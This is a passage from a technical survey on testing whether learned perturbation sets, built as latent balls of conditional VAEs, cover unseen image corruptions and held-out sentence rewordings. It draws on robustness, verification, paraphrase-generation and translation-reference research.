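A radius calibrated on fog and blur is not guaranteed to cover spatter, because the conformal guarantee holds only if new pairs are exchangeable with the validation pairs. The ball may still cover spatter, but this has to be tested on spatter data.

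Wong and Kolter had the data to answer it, but for the three kinds they kept out of training (Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) they report only the accuracy of classifiers. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the drop from clean images calculated from the other two columns:

| Training method | Clean | Unseen kinds | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.2 | 68.1 | 27.1 |
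| The twelve corruptions directly | 90.6 | 85.0 | 5.6 |
| Random outputs of the learned set | 94.5 | 89.6 | 4.9 |
| Adversarial training on the learned set | 94.6 | 89.9 | 4.7 |
| AugMix, which mixes generic image edits | 92.0 | 82.9 | 9.1 |
| Adversarial training on an ℓ2 norm ball | 90.8 | 82.8 | 8.0 |
| Adversarial training on an ℓ∞ norm ball | 89.7 | 80.3 | 9.4 |

Adversarial training on the learned set beats training on the corruptions directly by 4.9 points on the unseen kinds. The same classifier is also 4.0 points better on clean photographs, so most of the advantage is unrelated to unseen corruptions, and the result doesn't show that the set contains anything like them.

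The classifiers in the last three rows weaken the inference further. They used no learned set and no images from the benchmark, yet they recovered between 45% and 55% of the accuracy that ordinary training loses. The AugMix figure probably understates the method, since Wong and Kolter's retrained version did worse than its published results. A small norm ball around an image of a frog doesn't contain a heavily spattered version of that image, so a classifier can evidently get better at classifying spattered images without training on anything close to them.

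Classifiers trained with the same generator can also differ widely in accuracy on the unseen kinds. When Wong and Kolter trained with random noise in the latent codes instead of adversarial search, that accuracy was 84.2%, 83.9% or 65.0%, depending on the noise level. They did not retrain the generator, so its coverage of spatter was the same in every case.

An average over the three kinds doesn't show the accuracy on spatter. For example, 89.9% could be the average of 94% on Gaussian blur, 94% on saturation and less than 82% on spatter.

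Measuring coverage directly would not even require a new generator for these three. Wong and Kolter released their trained weights, so it is enough to search the ball of radius 28 for each spattered test photograph. To learn more than three kinds can tell us, we can leave out the training corruptions one at a time:

1. Remove every foggy image from the training and validation pairs, and train a generator on the other eleven corruptions.
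2. Set the radius using validation pairs of those eleven corruptions only.
3. Search the ball for each foggy test photograph. The encoder has never seen fog, so its mean may be a poor place to start, and the search should also try other starting codes.
4. Compare the errors with d(x, x̃), and with the errors of a generator that did train on fog.
5. Run the same search on decoys.
6. Repeat for each of the other corruptions.

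The decoys matter most when the result is good. If the ball reproduces unseen fog but also reproduces unrelated photographs, the result on fog shows only that the decoder is flexible. Leaving all four blurs out of training together is also worthwhile, because a generator trained on three of them can already approximate the fourth.

Wong and Kolter took 22 hours to train the CIFAR-10 generator on one graphics card, so training twelve generators would take 11 days. That is feasible, but the number of kinds would still limit the result, even with ten thousand test photographs of each kind. Even if the kinds were a random sample of everything that can happen to a photograph, covering three out of three would show only, with 95% confidence, that the method misses at most 63% of kinds. Covering twelve out of twelve would lower that limit to 22%.

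### Learned sets in verification

An oversized set is less of a danger for a proof than for a coverage test, because a classifier that gives the right answer on every image in a large set also does so on every smaller set inside it. But more proofs fail when the set is too large. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, show how a verifier can enlarge the set further. They check a classifier on every image decoded from the line between the codes of a face photograph and its mirror image. Many verifiers enclose the decoded images in a convex set, which must include the pixel-by-pixel average of the two faces, a nonsensical image. Mirman and colleagues instead use chains of line segments and boxes, which follow the decoded images more closely.

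A set that is too small is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds but leaves out real variations. Wu and colleagues certified classifiers on balls with radii between 0.05 and 0.5 in an eight-dimensional latent space. For fog on CIFAR-10, they certified 84 of 100 photographs at radius 0.1, 64 at 0.2 and 11 at 0.5. They don't report encoder norms or approximation errors for held-out pairs, so we can't tell what share of real foggy photographs any of these balls covers.

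Wu and colleagues support the sets with sample images and with Wong and Kolter's theorems, but the theorem on approximation error gives no useful guarantee at the small radii they certified. It applies only to balls of radius at least r, where a ball of radius r contains a share q of a standard normal distribution. In eight dimensions with q = 0.5, r is 2.7, more than five times the largest radius they certified. Bringing r down to 0.5 requires a q of about 0.000009. The guaranteed squared error is D/q, where D is the encoder's average error, so it becomes more than 100,000 times D. The balls may well cover plenty of mild fog, but showing that would take measurements. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems' assumptions may fail in practice, and they want people to check the generated shifts.

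*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, the doctoral thesis of their co-author Alexander Robey, has a chapter with the same title as their paper. The tables listed for that chapter cover the verifier's approximations, certified radii, solving times and robustness, but none gives an error on held-out pairs.

People who verify controllers that steer by camera have gone further towards measuring coverage. They use generators because, as *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) explains, no established method describes the range of images a camera might deliver. A generator can replace the camera, producing images from the vehicle's position and a few latent variables. The combined system then has few enough inputs to make proofs feasible.

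In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) built such a generator for an aircraft taxiing down a runway and measured its recall. For each real image, a verification tool finds the closest image the generator can produce, and the distribution of these distances shows how much of the data the generator captures. This improves on gradient search because the tool searches the whole set of latent codes instead of following one path through it. The method is practical here because the images have only 8 × 16 pixels, the latent code is two numbers between −1 and 1, and the generator is a small piecewise-linear network.

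The real images in this test are the 10,000 training images, which Katz and colleagues assume represent what the controller will see. The generator has only two latent numbers, which leaves little room to memorise individual images, so held-out images from the same stretch of runway would probably give similar distances. But all the training images come from a 200-metre stretch in a flight simulator, and the test can't show how well the generator would do on another stretch or in different weather.

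The specification of the conditional GAN benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes no comparison with real images. A generator produces an image of a vehicle at a requested distance, and its discriminator estimates the distance from the image. Verifiers must prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance over a small range of input codes. The networks could meet this specification even if no camera would take such images.

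In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) do test on held-out images. They object that a GAN's noise vector has no physical meaning, so it's unclear which conditions a proof over a range of noise values covers. In their model, each latent number is a physical quantity such as the lighting, and they record its value with every simulated training image. They report that the model reproduces held-out frames more faithfully than GANs with up to 130 times as many parameters, in both aircraft taxiing and emergency braking.

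Recording the conditions makes a coverage test much easier. The values that produced a held-out frame are known, so decoding them gives an upper bound on the approximation error without an encoder or a search. The radius doesn't have to be guessed either, because the range of each latent number is a range of real conditions. Calculating a coverage figure would still require fixing a tolerance and counting the frames within it. The approach works only for conditions that someone thought to vary and could measure. If the simulator varies the lighting but never produces fog, the model has no latent number for fog, and widening the ranges won't add one.

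## Recovering a held-out sentence from a latent code

The coverage test for photographs needs a generator that starts from x, an encoder that places each pair in the latent space, a distance with a tolerance, and a search of the latent ball. All four exist for sentences. But words are discrete, and a text decoder usually generates them one at a time, so applying the test to sentences also requires changing its later steps.

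### A CVAE for paraphrases

*A Deep Generative Framework for Paraphrase Generation* (Gupta, Agarwal and colleagues, 2017) trains a CVAE on pairs of sentences with roughly the same meaning. This model is the closest text counterpart to Wong and Kolter's image generator. Its networks are LSTMs, which process a sentence one word at a time. The encoder takes the original x and the rewording x̃ and returns a mean and a standard deviation for each of 1,100 latent dimensions. The decoder starts from a summary of x and receives the code z at every word it generates.

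This generator has no prior network, unlike the image generator. Every sentence has the same standard normal prior, so a latent ball would always be centred at zero, and the encoder norm is the length of the encoder's mean.

Gupta and colleagues paraphrase a sentence by drawing a code from the prior and decoding it, then drawing again for another variant. They don't restrict the codes to a radius. In 1,100 dimensions, nearly all draws have a length close to 33, so the method almost never produces codes near the prior mean.

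They tested the model on 4,000 held-out pairs of questions that Quora, a question-and-answer site, had marked as duplicates. They compared each generated question with the held-out rewording, using three scores from machine translation:

- BLEU measures how many of the output's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference, and penalises outputs that are too short.
- METEOR also gives credit for synonyms and for different forms of the same word.
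- Translation error rate (TER) is the number of edits needed to turn the output into the reference, divided by the reference's length.

With 150,000 training pairs, the better of the two models had an average BLEU of 26.2 and a TER of 52.1%, or about one edit for every two words. Like the expected error for images, these figures measure what random codes produce. They don't show whether some other code would have produced the held-out question.

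Gupta and colleagues also report scores for the best variant of each question, but they choose that variant by its similarity to x. They write that choosing it by its similarity to x̃ would be "unfair" because a working paraphrase system doesn't have x̃. That is right for judging such a system, but a coverage test checks whether the set contains x̃ at all, so it has to use x̃ to choose the code, as the image search does.

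Choosing the variant most similar to x raised BLEU from 26.2 to 31.4, which suggests that returning x unchanged would also score well. Gupta and colleagues do not report a score for that baseline.

The pairs also need checking. The same paper uses captions that different people wrote for the same picture. One example pairs "A man with luggage on wheels standing next to a white van" with "A white van is driving through a busy street". Human judges gave the reference captions an average relevance of 3.38 out of 5, compared with 4.82 for the Quora questions. Failing to turn the first caption into the second is not a fault in a generator, so a coverage figure from the captions would be too low by an unknown amount.

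### When the encoder output matches the prior

An image decoder has to get everything about the fog from the code. During training, a text decoder also gets information about x̃ from the true preceding words, which are supplied as it predicts each word and often make the next word easy to predict. For example, after "The plan did not get past the", it can predict "committee" with little help from the code.

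Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) describe the resulting failure, called posterior collapse, in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*. Early in training, the codes are mostly noise, so the decoder learns to predict words without them. Encoding information about the sentence then doesn't improve the decoder's predictions, and the encoder can bring the KL divergence to zero by returning the prior for every input. Once it does, almost no gradient passes between the two networks, and training stays in that state. In their experiments, most training runs with most settings ended in posterior collapse.

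Posterior collapse makes the encoder estimate of the radius useless. If the encoder's output always equals the prior, its mean is always the prior mean, so every encoder norm is zero. The largest norm among the validation pairs is then zero, and so is the 951st smallest of 1,000. A ball of radius zero contains the encoder's mean for every new pair, so the conformal guarantee holds. But the decoder produces the same sentence for every code, so S(x) has only one member. Coverage is the share of pairs for which that sentence is x̃, which may well be zero.

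A partial collapse is harder to notice. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, a language model without a code needed 100 nats per test sentence. The autoencoder needed 101, including 2 from the KL divergence. Since the squared encoder norm is at most twice the KL divergence, the root-mean-square norm was at most 2. With an average divergence of 2 nats, a random draw from the encoder's distribution can also distinguish between at most about seven equally likely sentences.

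Bowman and colleagues needed two remedies to reach this result. They started the KL term's weight at zero and raised it gradually to one, and they hid some of the preceding words from the decoder. Hiding all of them raised the KL divergence to 15 nats, but the total loss rose to 125 and the sampled sentences were no longer plausible English.

The calibration rule for images already reveals the collapse, because it includes an encoder norm only if decoding the encoder's mean reproduces x̃. In a collapsed model, the decoded mean almost never reproduces x̃, and searching for another latent code doesn't help, so the calibrated radius becomes infinite instead of zero.

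Exchanging codes gives a more direct diagnosis:

1. Compute log p(x̃ | z, x) for each held-out pair, using the encoder's own code for that pair.
2. Compute it again with the same x and x̃ but a code from a different pair.
3. Average the difference. If it is close to zero, the code tells the decoder nothing about x̃.
4. Decode several codes for the same x without supplying any words of x̃, and count the distinct sentences.

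The last step is informative even without held-out pairs. In *Stochastic Wasserstein Autoencoder for Probabilistic Sentence Generation* (2018), a variational autoencoder trained without gradually increasing the KL weight decoded different random codes into nearly identical sentences. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) describes a related problem in systems that turn brain recordings into text. Some scored about as well on random noise as on real recordings when the evaluation supplied the true preceding words.

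Researchers have since found other remedies. *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention* (2023) lists several, including raising the KL weight in repeated cycles and giving the encoder extra training, and favours combining a gradual increase in the weight with a threshold on the KL term. *On the Importance of the Kullback-Leibler Divergence Term in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) controls the size of the divergence explicitly. This makes the encoder norm even harder to interpret, because choosing a target for the divergence also sets the scale of the radius. If training holds the divergence near 15 nats, for example, the root-mean-square norm can't exceed √30, or about 5.5, whatever the rewordings are like.

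A very small KL weight avoids collapse but can leave gaps in the latent space, where codes decode to poor sentences. With a weight of 0.001, the model in *Natural Language Generation with Neural Variational Models* (2018) behaved almost like an ordinary autoencoder. Models that reconstructed sentences better generally had these gaps. A ball large enough to contain the good codes would then also contain many codes that decode poorly.

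The encoder's mean can be a poor code even when the model avoids collapse. Bowman and colleagues decoded the means for three sentences. "I went to the kitchen" came back unchanged, "how are you doing?" became "what are you doing?", and "we looked out at the setting sun" became "they were laughing at the same time". The codes seem to capture a sentence's length, grammar and topic better than its words, and the copies got worse as sentences got longer. For text, then, the encoder's mean is mainly useful as a starting point in the search for a better code.

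### Distances between sentences

Before measuring any distance, we have to settle what the output for a code is. A text decoder gives a probability for every possible next word, and sampling from these can produce different sentences from one code. Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at each step and so gives exactly one sentence per code. With that rule, g(z, x) is a function again, and the learned set is the collection of sentences that greedy decoding produces from codes in the ball. (Beam search, which keeps several partial sentences and returns the most probable result, also works if its settings stay fixed.)

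Let x be "The committee rejected the plan" and let the held-out rewording x̃ be "The plan did not get past the committee". The table compares x̃ with five possible outputs. Edits are single-word insertions, deletions and replacements, and BLEU ranges from 0 to 1. The last column is the cosine similarity between word counts, one of the simplest embeddings.

| Output | Same meaning as x̃ | Exact match | Edits | BLEU | Cosine |
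|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan did not get past the committee | yes | yes | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The plan failed to get past the committee | yes | no | 2 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| The committee turned the plan down | yes | no | 7 | 0 | 0.67 |
| The committee rejected the plan | yes | no | 6 | 0 | 0.72 |
| The plan did get past the committee | no | no | 1 | 0.52 | 0.95 |

Exact match rejects all three equivalent sentences along with the false one. Edit distance, BLEU and cosine similarity are worse, because they place the sentence that reverses the meaning closer to x̃ than any of the equivalent ones. Any tolerance on these measures that accepts "failed to get past" therefore also accepts "did get past".

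Real generators can match most of a reference sentence's words and still change its meaning. Given a question about digital marketing courses in Pune, Gupta and colleagues' model produced "Which is the best digital Tech training institute in Hyderabad?" The reference was "Which is the best digital marketing training institute in Pune?" Eight of the ten words match, but an answer to the generated question would be for the wrong city.

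A learned embedding should do better than word counts on "turned down", because it can place phrases with similar uses close together, but for the same reason it can also place opposites close together. When Bowman and colleagues decoded codes along a straight line through their latent space, "i want to be with you" was followed directly by "i do n't want to be with you". They also observed that sentences with similar grammar and topic but opposite sentiment can have similar embeddings. A classifier they trained to recognise paraphrases from these embeddings was 72.9% accurate, slightly below the 73.2% of a method based on simple word features. These results come from one autoencoder from 2015, and newer embeddings may separate negations much better, but anyone using an embedding as the distance should first measure how far apart it puts sentences like those in the table.

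The distance used in this test has to measure the change in wording that the perturbation set is supposed to capture. Distance in an embedding that measured only meaning, even perfectly, would not work. Since x and x̃ have the same meaning, the do-nothing baseline would be zero, and a generator that always returned x would cover every pair. The test therefore needs a separate check that meaning is preserved.

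The probability of x̃ given the code looks like a way around all this, since it needs no comparison between sentences. The decoder computes it as a product over the T tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation) of x̃:

p(x̃ | z, x) = p(x̃₁ | z, x) · p(x̃₂ | x̃₁, z, x) · … · p(x̃_T | x̃₁, …, x̃_{T−1}, z, x)

For images, a high likelihood means a small squared error, but the text decoder's likelihood has no such relation to squared error. Its last layer gives every token a probability above zero, so every string has a positive probability under every code, including the reversed sentence and a string of random words. Any such decoder can therefore produce x̃, so the test needs a threshold.

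If p(x̃ | z, x) is above ½, greedy decoding must return x̃. This probability is the product of the token probabilities, and no factor can be smaller than the product, so each true token has a probability above ½ and is the most likely token at its step. The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. Nine tokens with a probability of 0.4 each give a product of about 0.00026, and greedy decoding still returns the sentence if every alternative is below 0.4.

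Lower thresholds can accept the wrong sentence. Suppose a code gives each of the nine tokens in our x̃ (eight words and an end mark) a probability of 0.99, except that after "The plan did" it gives "not" 0.35 and "get" 0.6. The probability of x̃ is then 0.32, which is a high geometric mean of 0.88 per token. But greedy decoding picks "get" and will probably continue by saying that the plan did get past the committee. A likelihood threshold also rejects valid alternatives, since a code that produces "failed to get past" with near certainty leaves little probability for "did not get past".

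The safest way to compute a coverage rate is to count a pair as covered only if greedy decoding reproduces the held-out sentence exactly, ignoring case and punctuation. This undercounts, but every pair it counts is certainly covered. People can then judge the near misses, and a second rate can include those they accept as equivalent. A separate problem is that most sentences can be reworded in many ways, so a single held-out rewording may not be a fair target.

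### Supplied prefixes and free decoding

The image search follows the gradient of the squared error, but greedy decoding has no useful gradient, because small changes to the code usually leave every word the same until one is suddenly replaced. The search therefore has to maximize log p(x̃ | z, x), which changes smoothly with the code. Computing this requires giving the decoder the true preceding words at every step, as in training. But to find out whether the set contains x̃, we have to let the decoder continue from its own words.

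In the example above, the decoder chooses the right token at eight of nine positions (89%) when it receives the true prefix. When it uses its own output as the prefix, it gets the fourth token wrong, so every later prediction is based on an incorrect prefix. Only the first three tokens are in the right place.

In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) measured this gap by searching for a single input vector that makes an unmodified language model write out a given passage from a book. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy was 99.1% with supplied prefixes and 0.4% with free greedy decoding. The few errors with supplied prefixes were concentrated in the first two tokens, and in free decoding all later tokens depend on those two.

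In another experiment, on passages of 1,568 tokens, accuracy with supplied prefixes was 99.96%, or less than one wrong token per passage on average. Free decoding averaged 40.44%, with a standard deviation of 48.63 percentage points, so many passages were recovered almost completely and many others hardly at all.

Accuracy measured with supplied prefixes is certain to hold under free decoding only if it is perfect. If the true token is the most probable one at every position, greedy decoding picks the first token correctly, then has the right prefix for the second, and so on to the end. Tarasov and colleagues therefore fit the vector to the first token of a passage, add one token at a time, and stop when they can no longer reach 100% accuracy. For the same Llama model, the resulting passages averaged 1,438 tokens, and all were reproduced exactly under free decoding.

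Average accuracy can misrank two decoders by favoring the one that reproduces fewer texts perfectly. Sastre and Rosá (2025), in *Memory Tokens*, ran a similar search on 20 text fragments of about 100 characters each. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model had an average accuracy of 0.90 with supplied prefixes and reproduced 15 fragments perfectly. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 0.87 but reproduced 17 perfectly.

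A coverage test should therefore report the results of free decoding and the accuracy with supplied prefixes for every pair. Coverage is the share of pairs that free decoding reproduces. The accuracy with supplied prefixes helps explain the failures. If it is high, the search has probably come close, and the position of the first wrong word shows where more optimisation might help. If it is no higher than with a code from another pair, either the search has made no progress or the decoder isn't using the code.

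The search should also decode freely every few steps and keep any code that returns x̃, since the code with the highest likelihood does not always decode correctly.

### Sentences recovered without a radius

Several studies show that a search can find codes for sentences a model never saw in training. Subramani, Bowman and Cho (2019), in *Can Unconditional Language Models Recover Arbitrary Sentences?*, trained LSTM language models on up to 50 million sentences from news articles and froze the models. For each of 100 sentences from later articles, they searched from ten starting points for a vector z that raises the sentence's probability when added to the model's internal state at every step. They then decoded from z by beam search, without supplying the true words or length.

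The largest model recovered the sentences almost perfectly when the vectors had 4,096 dimensions, the size of the model's internal state. Exact match was 99.0%, compared with 94.5% at 8,192 dimensions and 12.5% at 128. The smallest model never got above 73.0%. These figures are from Subramani and colleagues' results table, but their conclusion attributes the near-perfect recovery to vectors with 8,192 dimensions.

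(Their formula defines exact match as the share of positions with the right token. But the share of a sentence that is right before the first error can't be larger than that, and in every row of the table it is. The reported figures are probably shares of whole sentences, which is the more useful measure here.)

Longer sentences were harder to recover. For most combinations of model and vector size, recovery fell towards zero beyond about 30 tokens, but it stayed at 80% or more for the largest model with vectors of at least 4,096 dimensions. It therefore makes sense to report coverage separately by sentence length, as with the different corruptions.

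The results depended heavily on the optimiser. The figures above come from a conjugate gradient method, which reached BLEU scores between 81.1 and 99.8 out of 100 in the best setting for each model. When Subramani and colleagues switched to Adam, a standard optimiser for neural networks, BLEU was no higher than 1.0 in those settings. Someone who had tried only Adam would have concluded that the models could reproduce almost none of these sentences. It is therefore essential to run the search on the generator's own outputs as a control, as in the image test.

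Later work uses much larger models and longer texts. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) placed one trainable vector in front of a text and adjusted it for up to 5,000 steps while the language model stayed frozen. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one vector was enough for 1,568 tokens. This held for both book passages, which the model may have seen in training, and fan fiction published after October 2024, which it almost certainly had not. They counted a text as recovered if the model predicted 99% of its tokens correctly when given the correct preceding tokens. That allows 15 errors in 1,568 tokens, so the results of Tarasov and colleagues are a better guide to what free decoding would return.

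The maximum length depends on how unpredictable the text is. Kuratov and colleagues found that one vector can reduce a given model's uncertainty about a text by a roughly fixed number of bits, about 4,900 for this Llama model on books. A text that needs fewer bits than this limit can be recovered without errors. Bowman's small language model needed an average of 100 nats, or 144 bits, to encode a Penn Treebank sentence, so one vector can hold more than thirty times the information in an ordinary sentence.

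The same model could also reproduce up to 792 tokens of words drawn at random from a dictionary. These random words serve as decoys, as in the image test. Recovering a held-out rewording from an unrestricted vector is therefore not evidence of coverage, because the same procedure would also recover the rewording's negation, a sentence about something else or a list of random words.

These studies also don't give a radius that someone could use later, because their vectors have no prior mean to measure from and no prior standard deviation to use as a unit. Each search stops at the first solution it reaches, so the length of that vector is a poor estimate of the shortest length that would work. Kuratov and colleagues ran their search repeatedly on the same 64-token texts from different starting points, and the resulting vectors were about as dissimilar as vectors for different texts. On the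 straight line between two vectors for one text, they always found points that decoded with errors. Tarasov and colleagues started from the same point with different learning rates and also found equally good vectors that were far apart and nearly at right angles.

### Searching inside the ball

These recovery studies set no radius, and Gupta and colleagues ran no search, so neither kind of experiment measures how many held-out rewordings a latent ball covers. Combining them would. With a paraphrase CVAE that has passed the code-exchange check, the procedure for each held-out pair is:

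1. Take starting codes inside the ball from the encoder, as for images.
2. Raise log p(x̃ | z, x) by gradient steps with the true prefix supplied, returning to the ball after each step.
3. Decode greedily at regular intervals without the prefix, and stop if the output is x̃.
4. If it is, repeat the search in smaller balls to find a shorter code. The shortest length found is the pair's calibration score.
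5. Run the same search on decoys.

The most useful decoys for text are small edits of x̃ that change its meaning, such as removing "not", changing a number or swapping a city. A classifier should often treat these differently from x, so a ball that reproduces them is too large for training or verification, even if it covers many true rewordings. The path that Bowman and colleagues decoded suggests this will be a common problem, since a sentence and its negation can be neighbours in the latent space. Random word strings are a weaker test, because a ball can exclude all of them and still contain the negation of every sentence.

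Searching separately for each pair is practical. Sastre and Rosá needed an average of 147 steps to make the 8-billion-parameter Llama model reproduce a 100-character fragment. At about eight steps per second on one graphics processor, that takes about 18 seconds per fragment, or five hours for 1,000. A search confined to a ball would probably take more steps and would need several starting points, but each step should be faster because a paraphrase CVAE is a far smaller network.

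## What a held-out set of rewordings stands for

Recovering a held-out rewording shows that the learned set covers that one pair. A coverage rate is meant to estimate how often the set covers untested pairs, and whether it can depends on where the held-out rewordings came from.

The CIFAR-10 test includes all twelve corruptions of every photograph, but no program can list all the sentences that mean the same as "The committee rejected the plan". The held-out set for this sentence contains only the few rewordings that some people or models happened to write.

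Let Q(x̃ | x) be the probability that a particular source, such as a group of people following an instruction, rewords x as x̃. For one sentence, the coverage rate estimates

Σ Q(x̃ | x) · c(x, x̃)

where the sum runs over all possible rewordings, and c is 1 if the latent ball reproduces x̃ and 0 otherwise. A different source can give a different rate even if the generator and the radius stay the same. Because the conformal guarantee depends on the source too, a radius calibrated to miss 5% of the rewordings that students write could miss half of those that lawyers write.

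To see how much a few rewordings leave out, we need collections meant to include every possible rewording. The largest come from machine translation, where researchers wanted to compare a system's output with every correct translation. Correct translations of the same sentence are mostly rewordings of each other, so these collections can substitute for paraphrase sets, though imperfectly, because an ambiguous original can have correct translations that differ in meaning. For example, a Chinese noun often isn't marked as singular or plural, so "plan" and "plans" can both be correct.

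### Attempts to list every correct sentence

In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) had annotators write networks of equivalent English translations for 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, which averaged 24 words. An annotator lists alternatives for short phrases and combines them into longer ones, and every path through the finished network is a complete sentence. A network with ten places and five options at each gives almost ten million sentences. Each original sentence took an annotator two to two and a half hours.

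| Networks combined | Median size, Arabic originals | Median size, Chinese originals |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 1.5 million | 5.2 million |
| Two annotators | 47 million | 110 million |
| All annotators | 21 billion | 26 billion |
| All annotators, exchanging phrases | 210 billion | 850 billion |

The last row includes new sentences that mix one annotator's phrases with another's.

The thirtyfold rise in network size from one annotator to two on the Arabic sentences must come mainly from some annotators building far larger networks than others, because combining two sets can at most double the size of the larger one. These sizes therefore don't show how much the annotators agreed.

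A better test is whether the networks contain translations that other people wrote independently. Dreyer and Marcu found it "somewhat disappointing" that the networks often don't. They counted the word edits needed to turn each human translation into the nearest sentence in the network, then divided by that sentence's length. The average was 19% for Arabic and 34% for Chinese, or roughly five and eight edits in a 24-word sentence. They don't report what share of translations needed no edits, which would be the exact-match coverage rate. About half of the edits were minor, such as an optional "the", a variant spelling, or "this" in place of "that".

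Much larger networks hardly reduced the distance. On a subset of 82 sentences, exchanging phrases made the typical network ten times as large for Arabic and over thirty times as large for Chinese. The distance fell only from 18.4% to 17.9% for Arabic and from 28.0% to 27.6% for Chinese. Adding a third annotator changed the distances by at most one percentage point, and Dreyer and Marcu concluded that two or three annotators are enough. That may be true for scoring translation systems, but in a coverage test, a distance that levels off at 18% shows only that more work of the same kind won't add the missing sentences.

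Bojar, Macháček and colleagues (2013), in *Scratching the Surface of Possible Translations*, measured how much two people's lists of translations of the same sentence overlap. Their translators spent up to two hours on each of 50 English news sentences, writing rules that generate Czech translations. Those who wrote the rules in a programming language produced 255,000 translations per sentence on average, and those who used a web page produced 49,000. For the 25 sentences with two lists, an average of 4.4% of the translations on either list were on both. The overlap was below 10% for all but two very short sentences.

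To turn an overlap J into coverage, we need the sizes of the lists. If they are equal, each contains 2J/(1 + J) of the other, which is 8.4% for J = 4.4%. For one sentence, the lists had 196,000 and 943,000 translations. At the average overlap, the longer list would contain 24% of the shorter one, and the shorter list 5% of the longer one. A list that one translator carefully builds in two hours may therefore contain less than a tenth of the translations another translator considers correct.

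If two lists of equal length were independent random samples of all correct translations, each would contain 8.4% of the total, so there would be about twelve times as many correct translations as in either list. The real total is probably larger, because the translators could consult the same existing translations, which makes their lists more alike. The released collection, *Many Czech References for 50 Sentences Selected from WMT11 Data* (2013), has 15.4 million sentences and is probably still far from complete.

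Two translators can agree on most word choices and still produce sets of sentences with a low overlap. Suppose a sentence has eight places where the wording can vary, and at each place the second translator lists three quarters of the first translator's options. The second translator's set then contains 0.75⁸, or 10%, of the first translator's sentences, although most of the others differ from a sentence in that set in only two or three places. Exact match undercounts coverage for the same reason, so it helps to report the number of edits for the pairs that fail to match.

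Building the networks automatically would save the hours of work. *Automated Paraphrase Lattice Creation for HyTER Machine Translation Evaluation* (Apidianaki, 2018) reports that this approach works well on small, carefully curated data but only moderately well on larger, noisier datasets.

### Accepted answers weighted by learners

The language-learning app Duolingo marks learners' answers by comparing them with lists of accepted translations that people have written and checked. In *Simultaneous Translation and Paraphrase for Language Education*, Mayhew, Bicknell and colleagues (2020) turned the lists for five languages into a competition called STAPLE. A system receives a short English sentence and must produce as many of the accepted translations as it can.

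Each accepted translation has a weight based on how often learners wrote it in October and November 2019. The weights grow roughly with the square root of the count and add up to one for each sentence. Smoothing leaves some weight for translations that no learner wrote. The score combines two quantities:

- Weighted recall is the total weight of the accepted translations that the system produced. This is a coverage rate in which common translations count for more.
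- Precision is the share of the system's outputs that are on the accepted list.

The score for a sentence is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, called weighted F1, and the final score is the average over 500 test sentences. A system can't score well by producing everything, because that would lower its precision. Decoys similarly reveal when a latent ball is too large.

| Target language | Accepted translations per sentence | Amazon Translate | Best system | Ten highest-weighted accepted translations |
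|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian | 67.2 | 0.281 | 0.555 | 0.735 |
| Japanese | 330.2 | 0.043 | 0.318 | 0.302 |
| Korean | 301.0 | 0.041 | 0.404 | 0.350 |
| Portuguese | 135.7 | 0.213 | 0.552 | 0.655 |
| Vietnamese | 56.5 | 0.198 | 0.558 | 0.789 |

Amazon Translate, one of two baselines, gives one translation per sentence. The other, a small network trained only on the competition's data, gives ten and scored between 0.033 and 0.254. The last column is the score of an imaginary system that always returns the ten accepted translations with the highest weights. Its precision is perfect, so its score is 2R/(1 + R) for a weighted recall of R. If all the Japanese sentences were alike, a score of 0.302 would mean a recall of about 18%, so ten correct translations of a short sentence would leave out more than four fifths of the weight.

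Mayhew and colleagues write that the top teams did at least as well as a hypothetical system with only five translations. Their results clearly support this only for Japanese and Korean. In Vietnamese, the hypothetical system scores 0.692 and the best real system scores 0.558.

One team used autoencoders, including one based on a CVAE, and trained them only on the competition's data. The team scored 0.194 in Japanese, well above both baselines but below the systems first trained on large translation corpora. This score depends on which sentences the team chose to submit, so it doesn't measure what a search over latent codes would have found.

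The accepted lists also have gaps. Duolingo (2020) calls them comprehensive "though not exhaustive, per se". For "I exercise", about half the systems used a Japanese word for "I" that sounds young or masculine. Mayhew and colleagues consider this arguably correct, though beginners would be unlikely to use it. It was not on the list, so those systems lost precision for an answer that a Japanese speaker might well give.

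Bremerman, Khayrallah and colleagues (2020), in *On the Evaluation of Machine Translation n-best Lists*, tested whether such gaps matter when comparing systems. They removed the least frequent accepted translations from the Japanese and Portuguese lists and ranked 82 systems again. The rankings hardly changed, so the researchers expect that adding more rare translations wouldn't change them much either. An incomplete list can therefore be good enough to decide which of two generators covers more, but not to measure what share of all correct rewordings either one covers.

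### Coverage of people and coverage of wordings

Even with a complete list, we would have to decide how much each rewording counts. Suppose 100 people reword "The committee rejected the plan". Fifty write "The committee turned down the plan", twenty "The committee turned the plan down" and ten "The committee voted the plan down". The other twenty each write a wording that nobody else uses, so there are 23 distinct wordings. One latent ball reproduces only the three common wordings, and another reproduces only the twenty unique ones.

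| Way of counting | Ball with the three common wordings | Ball with the twenty unique wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people | 80% | 20% |
| Share weighted by square roots of counts | 42% | 58% |
| Share of distinct wordings | 13% | 87% |

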